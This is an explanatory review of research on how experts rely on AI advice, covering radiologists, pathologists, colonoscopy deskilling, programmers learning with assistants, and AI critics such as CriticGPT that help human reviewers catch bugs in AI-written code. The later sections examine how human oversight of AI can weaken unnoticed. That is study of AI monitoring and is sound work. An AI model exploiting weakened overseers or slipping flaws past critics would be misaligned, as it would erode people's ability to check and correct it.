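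The samples also matter, so calibration can't be the whole explanation. Yu and colleagues left out design 3 and 52 radiologists from design 1. Martin tried to reproduce their sample from a list of 140 radiologists supplied for replication, but couldn't verify that the group was the same. In that subsample, neither trait was significant even with both in the model, and both estimates were about a third smaller. So if Yu and colleagues had added calibration to their analysis, they might well have found neither trait significant.

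Weaker radiologists probably gain slightly more from this AI, and good calibration may add a little to the gain. Neither trait predicts the effect well enough to decide who should have the AI, so Yu and colleagues recommend testing each radiologist's response directly.

### Would training calibration help?

INFORMS's *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?*, a press release from the publisher of *Management Science*, advises managers in its subtitle to start by helping staff understand their strengths and weaknesses. In Caplin and colleagues' experiment, AI reduced the gap in accuracy between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles by 34%. They estimate that the reduction would have been 61% if everyone had been perfectly calibrated.

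That calculation assumes that people who became better calibrated would start to use AI like those who already were. The experiment randomized AI assistance but not calibration. People who are careful, or comfortable with probabilities, may be both better calibrated and better at weighing advice, and training might improve their calibration without improving how they weigh advice. Adjusting for scores on a short reasoning test left the calibration result almost unchanged, which rules out one such explanation but not the others. Caplin and colleagues leave the effect of training to future work, and Martin says his coefficients don't describe the effect of changing a radiologist's calibration.

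The effect of training would also depend on how accurate the AI is compared with the person. Most of the age-guessers were overconfident and less accurate than the AI, so training that lowered their confidence would probably have helped. But a radiologist who is more accurate than the AI could give up more right answers if training made them less confident.

*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) comes closer to a direct test, because it compared a group whose condition was designed to calibrate their self-confidence with a group in an ordinary condition. When participants disagreed with the AI, those in the calibrated group went with the more confident side more often than those in the other group did. Only the calibrated group ended up more accurate than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time. But its participants were already right 78% of the time before they saw the AI's suggestions, so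 much of their advantage came from their own better answers.

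## Pathologists under time pressure

How much an expert relies on AI may depend on working conditions as well as skill and confidence. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked pathologists, who examine tissue for signs of disease, to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. They gave the pathologists only ten seconds for some of these estimates and measured how far they moved towards an AI's answer.

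The estimated percentage of tumour cells in a sample matters because many DNA tests work only if the sample contains enough tumour DNA. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage, the laboratory may test a sample with too few tumour cells and miss a mutation. An underestimate can lead to an unnecessary second biopsy, according to *Estimating Tumor Proportion in Smear Slides for Reliable Molecular Analysis*. Counting cells by hand takes too long, so pathologists usually judge by eye. Judging by eye is hard, partly because tumour cells are often bigger than the cells around them and so fill more of the image than their number would suggest.

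Experts disagree a lot when they estimate the percentage of tumor cells in a sample. In *Automated tumor analysis for molecular profiling in lung cancer*, two pathologists' estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points on 51 of 136 slides. In *Pathologist Computer-Aided Diagnostic Scoring of Tumor Cell Fraction* (2023), Frei, Oberson and colleagues showed ten images to 69 pathologists in Switzerland, and the answers for one image ranged from 20% to 90%.

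### Ten seconds per image

Rosbach and colleagues recruited 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of pathology staff. Fifteen of the 28 had more than 15 years of experience. Everyone made estimates from 20 images without AI, then from the same 20 with AI two weeks later. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. These images blurred after 7.5 seconds, but participants could still answer after the countdown ended.

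This experiment used a real AI's mistakes, unlike the radiology experiments with planted errors. The AI gave a percentage and could mark each cell it had detected with a coloured dot. It was very accurate on about half the images and made many errors on the rest, probably because Rosbach and colleagues had trained it on only one of the three image collections they used.

| Average error (points) | Without AI | With AI |
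|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Ten-second countdown | 15.3 | 12.2 |

The improvement with AI was statistically significant. It looked larger under time pressure, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.46). Since everyone worked without AI first, practice may explain some of the improvement.

### Right answers overturned

One common DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%. In 67 of the 560 pairs of estimates, a participant switched to the AI's side of that threshold. Of these switches, 38 made a correct estimate wrong and 29 made a wrong estimate correct.

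Rosbach and colleagues describe the 38 cases as a 7% rate of automation bias, which is q2 × h in the earlier formula. The value of h must be higher than 7%, because the AI was wrong and the participant right in only some of the 560 cases.

Repairs came to about 5% of judgments, slightly fewer than new mistakes, even though the average error fell. This can happen because most improvements don't cross the 25% line. If the true figure is 50%, moving from 70% to 55% reduces the error but doesn't affect whether the laboratory runs the test. The gap between 38 new mistakes and 29 repairs is also small enough to be chance.

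Some of the 67 changes would probably have happened without AI. Bänfer, Diezko and colleagues (2026), in *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, had pathologists estimate the share of tumour cells that carried the protein PD-L1, then repeat the estimate the next day, both times without AI. In 8.6% of 4,441 pairs, the second estimate fell on the other side of a 50% cutoff. At that rate, 560 pairs would include about 48 changes, and roughly half of those, or about a third of the 67, would agree with the AI by chance. This estimate is rough because the task was different and the training used many cases close to a cutoff.

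### Measuring the pull of the AI's number

A standard measure of how much someone uses advice is the "weight of advice":

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A pathologist who first says 40%, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 50% has moved half way, for a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that always stays between 0 and 1:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

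Average reliance was 0.51, which the researchers interpret as moderate anchoring on the AI's number. It was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). In a regression predicting participants' final estimates, their first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimates had a weight of 0.44. The AI's weight rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it.

Both measures can show a pull towards the AI when there isn't one. Suppose a pathologist ignores the AI's estimate of 60%, but looks at the image again and changes their own from 40% to 30%. They have moved away from the AI, but the formula gives a reliance of 0.25 because it doesn't account for direction.

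A less obvious problem with the fitted weights is regression to the mean. When a pathologist's first estimate is unusually bad, the second will tend to be closer to the truth, and so closer to the estimate of a fairly accurate AI. Suppose the AI's estimate and both of the pathologist's have independent errors of the same size, and the true percentages vary twice as much as those errors. The regression would then give the AI's number a weight of 0.44 even if the pathologist never saw it. Real pathologists tend to repeat their own mistakes, which would lower that figure, but a large part of the AI's measured influence could still be an artefact.

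The AI almost certainly had some influence on the estimates. In Frei and colleagues' survey, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates for an image averaged 52 points without AI and 28 with it. A second look alone is unlikely to bring 69 people's estimates so much closer together.

The effect of time pressure is less certain. Hurried estimates probably vary more from one occasion to the next, which by itself would raise measured reliance. The increase was also small. If the AI's number is 20 points from the first estimate, an extra 0.06 of reliance moves the final estimate by about one point.

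Wrong advice overturned a right answer 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. The resulting errors were larger with the countdown (27.8 points against 19.4). In their first report on the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) concluded that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. The 8-point gap is weak evidence for this, because with so few cases it has a standard error of about 6 points.

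The countdown may not have created much pressure, since participants could answer late and were about equally confident with and without it. In a real laboratory, the pressure comes from the number of samples waiting.

### Experience protects and costs

More experienced participants relied less on the AI. Experience had four levels, from under five years to more than 15, and reliance fell by 0.06 with each level. This implies a gap of about 0.18 between the least and most experienced, although only two people were in the lowest group.

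Relying less on the AI helps when it is wrong and hurts when it is right. Suppose the AI's estimate is 20 points from a pathologist's first estimate. A pathologist with a reliance of 0.50 moves 10 points towards it, and one with 0.32 moves 6.4. The less reliant pathologist ends up 3.6 points closer to the truth if the first estimate was correct, and 3.6 points further away if the AI was correct. In this experiment the AI was closer to the truth in 297 cases and the first estimate was closer in 234, so relying less on the AI risked losing good advice in many cases.

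How much an expert should rely on the AI depends on how accurate each of them is. If their errors are independent and average out to zero, the weight on the AI that minimises the average squared error is:

ideal weight = s² / (s² + r²)

Here s is the typical size of the pathologist's error and r is the AI's. With an AI error of 15 points, a pathologist whose own error is 20 points should give the AI a weight of 0.64, and one whose error is 10 points should give it 0.31. So if experienced pathologists are more accurate, they should rely on the AI less. Advice raises the average squared error only when its weight is more than twice the ideal, so the pathologist with the 10-point error would still benefit from any weight up to about 0.62.

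Participants who were more confident when working without AI relied on it slightly less, while those who were more confident when working with it relied on it more. But they rated their confidence after answering, so agreeing with the AI may have made them more confident, rather than confidence leading them to rely on it.

### Missed cancers in the Paris study

In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) asked eight French pathologists to classify 115 throat biopsies as normal, low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia or invasive cancer. (Dysplasia is abnormal tissue that may become cancer.) Each pathologist read every slide twice, once with AI and once without, in random order and at least two weeks apart.

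AI raised average sensitivity for invasive cancer from 82.7% to 88.8%. The pathologists read cancer slides 312 times in each condition, so they missed the cancer in about 54 readings without AI and 35 with it.

The AI had also missed the cancer in 19 of those 35 readings, which came from six slides. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues call these errors "induced", but the pathologist had recognised the cancer without AI in only five of the 19. Pathologists might have missed the cancer in some of those five on a second unaided reading too, because the slides were hard to interpret. On one slide, normal-looking tissue covered the cancer.

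The study's warning about young pathologists rests on very few readings. A recently certified pathologist and a community pathologist who didn't specialise in this area missed cancers after accepting the AI's predictions of normal tissue or low-grade dysplasia. Two specialists also missed cancers but chose high-grade dysplasia, which is a less harmful mistake. One of them had rejected the AI's suggestion of low-grade dysplasia. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) defines AI-induced harm more strictly, requiring the pathologist to adopt the AI's wrong answer, so that reading wouldn't count.

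The AI had given low confidence scores to all six slides. The score measures the gap between the model's two highest probabilities, so it is low when the model rates two diagnoses as almost equally likely. The pathologists had received a tutorial and could see the score with a "low" or "high" label, but the less experienced ones seem to have ignored the warning. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues propose more training and a pop-up alert for low-confidence predictions.

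They didn't test the alert, but it would probably reduce the AI's benefit very little. They measured agreement with the reference diagnoses using kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. With AI, kappa rose from 0.73 to 0.81 on high-confidence predictions but only from 0.52 to 0.53 on low-confidence ones. So even if the alert made pathologists ignore low-confidence predictions altogether, their agreement with the reference diagnoses would barely fall on average.

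### When is moving towards the AI a bias?

Pathology researchers had already found that correct AI output can make readers more accurate and wrong output can make them less accurate. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* (Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues, 2020), 11 pathologists distinguished two types of liver cancer on 80 slides, with and without AI. Their average accuracy was 89.8% without it and 91.4% with it, not a significant difference. But correct AI output multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 4.3, and wrong output multiplied them by about 0.25. A pathologist with an 80% chance of being right alone would have about a 95% chance with correct output and a 50% chance with wrong output.

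| Tumours | Accuracy without AI | With AI, when it was right | With AI, when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 91.7% | 98.2% | 65.4% |
| Harder | 76.0% | 94.7% | 31.0% |

The first column covers all slides, and the slides the AI got wrong may have been harder for people too. Even so, the AI seems to have had more influence on the harder tumours.

None of this shows that the pathologists were biased. A rational reader would also move towards a fairly accurate AI's answer, and would move further when the slide was hard to interpret. Because the reader can't know which of the AI's answers are wrong, they would sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one. Following wrong advice is a bias only if the reader gave it more weight than the available evidence justified.

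An investigator could measure the pull by randomly assigning pathologists to see different AI numbers for the same image. If raising the AI's number by 20 points raised the pathologists' average final estimate by 8 points, the pull would be 0.4, and ordinary inconsistency couldn't explain it. The investigator would then need to compare 0.4 with the ideal weight, which depends on how accurate the pathologist and the AI are and how much their errors overlap. Agarwal and colleagues estimated a benchmark of this kind for radiologists.

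None of these pathology studies made both comparisons. Kiani et al. and Bellahsen-Harrar et al. varied the order of aided and unaided readings, which gives a fair estimate of the AI's average effect but not of the ideal response to it. In *iSight* (2026), eight pathologists could revise their answers immediately after seeing the AI's prediction. This avoids the drift in judgment that can occur when readings are two weeks apart, but people may be reluctant to change an answer they have just given.

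Rosbach and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that moving about half way toward advice is rational when the advice is well-intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. Their participants' average reliance was 0.51, almost exactly half way, so the average gives little reason to call the behaviour a bias.

There is some evidence that participants could tell good advice from bad. In the regression, the AI's number had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. But regression to the mean could explain part of this difference, because the AI is more likely to be closer when the first estimate was unusually bad.

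*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), another analysis of the same experiment, argues that participants showed confirmation bias, a preference for advice that fits what they already believe. When the AI shared a participant's error and was within 15 points of the first estimate, its number had a weight of 0.60 in the final answer. When it was more than 15 points away, its weight was 0.43. Participants were also more confident when the AI's number was close to their own.

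This could also be reasonable. An AI estimate far from a pathologist's own is some evidence that the AI has misread the image, and the coloured dots might confirm it. Agreement should raise confidence too, unless the AI tends to make the same mistakes as the pathologist. The analysis also included only cases where the final answer was wrong. When the AI's number was close to the pathologist's, it included only cases where all three estimates erred in the same direction. This selection favours cases in which participants stayed near a wrong AI estimate.

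The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If pathologists generally give AI too much weight, training them to be more sceptical should help. If they give it about the right weight on average but can't tell which outputs are wrong, more scepticism would lead them to reject good advice, and a reliable warning on doubtful cases would help them more.

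## Colonoscopy and coding: skill after working with AI

The experiments so far measured experts' performance with and without AI at about the same time. But months of working with AI could change how well an expert does alone. For example, a doctor might find more disease than before when using AI, but less than before when working without it.

Assisted performance can be a poor guide to unaided ability. In a logic puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved puzzles faster with AI than they did later without it. When working alone afterward, those who had asked for AI help solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. People chose whether to ask for help, so the slower solvers may have asked more often.

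Deskilling can happen only to people who already had the skill. A learner who lets the AI do the work can become just as dependent on it without losing any ability, because the ability never formed. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that both can apply to one person, such as a senior engineer who is learning an unfamiliar programming library. To show deskilling, investigators have to measure people's unaided performance before and after they work with AI, but to show that a skill failed to form, they need a comparison group that learned without AI.

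### Fewer growths found in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In a randomised trial of 685 patients described by Sánchez, AI raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, mostly by finding adenomas smaller than a centimetre.

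In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 with 648 from the three months after. All were done without AI, which the centres used on some days and not on others once they had introduced it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

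The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89). The rate fell at every centre, but by very different amounts. The "after" figures below are calculated from the counts that Budzyń and colleagues give.

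| Centre | Before AI | After AI, with AI off | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

Without Centre 3, the overall drop would be 4.5 points and would no longer be statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean could explain why the centres with the highest rates fell most. It probably explains only a small part of this pattern, because with about 200 patients per centre, chance would account for roughly two points of Centre 3's 12-point drop.

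Most doctors found adenomas less often than before, and only four found them more often. These individual results are very noisy because the average doctor contributed about 42 colonoscopies before AI and 34 after, which gives one doctor's change a standard error of around 10 percentage points. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, but with so few doctors, this difference could easily reflect where they worked.

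### Other explanations for the fall

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI's arrival from the effects of anything else that changed that winter. The later patients were slightly younger (a median age of 59 instead of 62), and younger people have fewer adenomas, but more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas than women. Adjusting for these differences barely changed the estimate, though unrecorded differences could still have affected it. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

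Workload is another possible explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI, and suggested that tired or hurried doctors may have missed more. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase to Poland suspending its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the number of colonoscopies in the study. However, patients from the waiting lists may have been less likely to have adenomas.

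The results on AI days fit that possibility. Equipment switched the AI on or off by date, so doctors couldn't reserve it for particular patients. On AI days the detection rate was 25.3%, higher than on the other days but still below the 28.4% from before AI was introduced. If fewer of the later patients had adenomas, the rate would be lower on both kinds of day. The data also fit Budzyń and colleagues' reading, that the doctors had become worse at working without AI and the AI made up only part of the loss. They add that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI if the doctors in them have declined in this way.

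Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues defend their study with a similar argument, that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change so quickly for reasons unrelated to AI. Both arguments are reasonable, and together they make a change in habits more likely than a loss of ability. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". In their paper, they suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it.

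Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, call this "skill reallocation". Doctors who can rely on the AI to spot growths may put less effort into watching every frame and more into exposing the whole bowel lining. That could be sensible when the AI is on, but when it is off, the doctor would be less vigilant and have no software to compensate. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for rigorous trials.

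*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that critics also point to other measures of detection, which didn't fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That is about the same proportional drop as in the detection rate, but the estimate is noisier (p = 0.071). The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but the study found too few of them to rule out a drop of a fifth.

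### Norway and Japan find no decline

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 mm across.

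| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection changed significantly from before AI to after it. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so a drop as large as the Polish one is unlikely but a smaller one is possible. AI hadn't improved their detection, and doctors who paid little attention to it would have had little reason to become less vigilant. The measure also leaves out the smallest polyps, where a decline might show up first.

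The less experienced doctors' apparent gain of 4.4 points came mainly from doctors with low detection rates performing few of the colonoscopies in the last period. After adjustment for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were almost unchanged (1.03 times the original). Trainees might be expected to improve over the roughly 17 months between the first and last periods, so these doctors could have learned less than expected. The trial had no group that trained without AI to test this.

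Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. But in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Kudo, Ide and colleagues found no decline at a Japanese hospital with an arrangement much like the Polish one. They put AI in half of the hospital's colonoscopy rooms for three years, and doctors worked both with and without it. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI held steady. Doctors who started with high detection rates seemed to improve, whereas in Poland the centres with the highest starting rates declined most.

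The Japanese result also has problems. Doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of the patients examined without AI and 0.7% of those examined with it. *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers' answer to critics, attributes the gap to unmeasured differences between the groups. Over three years, ordinary learning could also have hidden a modest loss of skill.

Sánchez considers only the Polish study and calls its evidence for deskilling a "signal" that needs confirmation. The Norwegian and Japanese results make a large, general loss of skill less likely. None of the three studies randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for months, which would be the most direct test.

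### Learning a new library with an AI assistant

Some of the evidence on failing to acquire a skill comes from randomised trials. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. All of them had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write a complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

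The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 marks out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant. Four people without AI ran out of time on the second program, so their group completed less of the work despite scoring higher on the quiz.

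The gap was largest on debugging questions, which tested whether people could find and explain errors in code. It was smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. That is plausible, but they hadn't planned to compare question types, and they didn't test the explanation.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it.

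| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
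| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI. People chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been stronger or more curious programmers to begin with, so these scores don't show that asking for explanations protects learning. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

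Other experiments have assigned people a way of using AI, which avoids self-selection. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues that Fan describes, about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable harm on the exam. *Borrowed or kept?* (2026) reports a similar result for written arguments. People told to adopt an AI's output later reasoned worse on their own than people who had never used it, while people who had to commit to a position before consulting the AI did not.

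AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a later test taken without it, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile, and the gain lasted at least a week. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* found a similar effect in surgical training, where learners whom an AI had guided through stitching a kidney wound still outperformed others when the guidance was off. So the harm in the coding trial may depend on having an assistant that will do the task for the learner.

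Shen and Tamkin gave the quiz right after the task, so their trial can't show whether the gap would last. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) provides some evidence from 55 programming students. Immediately after a session, 85% of those who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those who used AI. Two days later, the figures were 65% and 45%. The gap had narrowed, but 41% of the AI group now couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. On one of the tasks, the students without AI worked nearly twice as long, so some of their advantage may come from extra practice.

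### Which skills fade in the cockpit

Airline pilots had worked with automation for decades before doctors or programmers did. According to a summary by Margondai and colleagues, Casner and colleagues (2014) found that pilots could still control the aircraft manually fairly well, but had become worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Their minds also wandered more.

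The aviation evidence is mixed. In their reply to critics, Budzyń and his co-authors cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as showing that heavy automation weakened pilots' manual skills too. Still, Casner and colleagues' result suggests that experts could keep doing the routine parts of a job well while getting worse at recognising that something has gone wrong. The debugging gap in the coding trial looks similar, although the programmers had failed to learn a skill, while the pilots had presumably lost one.

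### A growing benefit and a weaker overseer

If unaided ability falls, AI assistance will look more useful than it is. At the Polish centres, the detection rate on days with AI was 2.9 points higher than on other days in the same months (25.3% against 22.4%), and 3.1 points lower than in the months before AI. Neither difference is statistically significant, but an evaluation that started after the AI arrived could have found only the increase.

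People can do good work with AI even if they have lost the skill to do it alone. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers and argues that a programmer who practises with AI can produce the same assisted results as one who lets it replace practice. Their results seem to differ in contests that ban AI, although this evidence is observational. An organisation that picks its overseers by their assisted work could therefore pick people who can't check the assistant.

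Randomised trials have shown that people who learn a task with an AI that supplies the answers can do worse without it soon afterwards. The claim that experienced overseers would gradually stop noticing their assistant's mistakes is an inference. The Polish study measured how often doctors found adenomas without AI, and Shen and Tamkin measured people's knowledge of a programming library an hour after they first encountered it. Neither tested whether people caught wrong advice from an AI. The inference also assumes that unaided skill is what lets people reject wrong advice. The radiology experiments support that only in part, since veteran readers also missed cancers that the AI had missed.

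A hypothetical example shows how such a decline could go unnoticed. Suppose an assistant is wrong on 10% of cases, and an overseer catches half of its mistakes and never overrules a correct answer. Together they are right 95% of the time. A year later, a better version of the assistant is wrong on 6% of cases, but the overseer catches only 30% of its mistakes. Their joint accuracy has risen to 95.8%, so the programme appears to be improving. If the assistant then meets an unfamiliar kind of case and is wrong 30% of the time, the overseer will miss mistakes on 21% of those cases, compared with 15% at the earlier catch rate.

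## Code review with AI critics

A code reviewer has to find faults in someone else's finished work, whereas the doctors and programmers in those studies were doing or learning a task themselves. On most software projects, a programmer submits each proposed change as a "pull request", and a colleague reads it before it becomes part of the program. The reviewer comments on anything that looks wrong, then approves the change or sends it back. As in breast screening, a reviewer can miss a real problem or raise a false one.

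Code review closely resembles overseeing AI because AI now often writes the code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) reports that developers now spend more time reviewing code than writing it, and that human reviewers can't keep up with what AI agents produce. One response is to give the reviewer an AI critic, which comments on the code first. The reviewer then has to judge both the code and the comments.

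### CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested this at OpenAI. The company trained ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rater who overlooks a bug rewards the model for writing it. McAleese and colleagues therefore trained a second model, CriticGPT, which was based on GPT-4, to help raters by quoting suspicious passages from an answer and commenting on each.

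To train CriticGPT, the researchers paid contractors to insert bugs into code, because it is hard to train a critic when nobody knows where the bugs are. A contractor edited a ChatGPT answer to add a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractor also checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

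In the main comparison, contractors wrote reviews either alone or starting from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. Contractors from the same pool rated the critiques without knowing where each came from.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did alone. McAleese and colleagues also used bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself and that a human rater had already spotted. On these, the three arrangements compared as follows:

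| Reviewer | Coverage of serious problems | Invented problems and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

With CriticGPT's help, the contractors' reviews became more complete but also contained more false or trivial complaints. Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments, and at the same rate of false or trivial complaints, the joint reviews covered more real problems than CriticGPT did alone at any setting. This is a form of complementarity, although raters didn't clearly prefer the joint reviews to CriticGPT's own. They chose CriticGPT's critiques over those of a contractor working alone in 63% of comparisons, and chose the joint critiques over the contractor's in 60%.

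McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did badly when working alone mainly because they wrote short reviews, and partly because they didn't know some of the programming libraries. Reviewers without those weaknesses might gain less. The published results pool all the contractors, so they can't show whether CriticGPT helped some and harmed others.

Two further experiments are harder to interpret. In the first, CriticGPT looked for problems in ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which were not code. When it claimed to find a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second rater marked down "flawless" answers that heavily only 6% of the time. Some of the difference must come from CriticGPT choosing worse answers, because the 6% figure wasn't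 limited to answers it had criticized. Some could also come from contractors believing false criticism.

Only the second experiment measured whether people reached the right verdict. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one of which failed its tests, and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. To find problems this hard, the researchers had to sample many ChatGPT solutions, and a single critique usually didn't identify the errors in those solutions.

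### Missed bugs against invented ones

A critic that makes more claims will catch more bugs and also invent more. McAleese and colleagues controlled this with a search procedure that generated 28 critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest value of:

reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages quoted

A larger bonus produces longer critiques. The researchers didn't know which bonus size would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole process for each size.

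In one example from the CriticGPT paper, ChatGPT had written a function meant to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so it would also have allowed files in a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT caught this security hole, but it also warned that opening files in read-only mode could create vulnerabilities, which is a poor reason to reject the code.

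Whether an extra comment is worth showing depends partly on the reviewer. Let p be the chance that the comment is right, and let a and h be the chances that the reviewer accepts it if it is right or wrong. If acting on a real bug saves V hours, acting on a false one wastes C hours, and checking takes t hours, then the comment is worth showing when:

p × a × V > (1 − p) × h × C + t

Suppose a reviewer accepts 80% of a critic's correct comments (a = 0.8) and 30% of its wrong ones (h = 0.3), loses one hour by accepting a wrong comment (C), and spends 0.2 hours on each comment (t). A comment about a serious bug that would take ten hours to deal with later is worth showing if it has more than a 6% chance of being right. For a trivial bug that would take half an hour, the chance has to be above 71%. For a more credulous reviewer, who accepts 70% of wrong comments (h = 0.7), the thresholds rise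 to 10% and 82%. These numbers are hypothetical, but they suggest that a critic should mention possible serious bugs even when it is unsure, but raise style issues only when it is fairly confident. They also suggest that the best length of critique differs between reviewers.

The formula assumes that the reviewer wouldn't have found the bug without the comment and that reading the comment doesn't affect how they read the rest of the code. The second assumption may well be wrong.

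### Do reviewers look only where the AI points?

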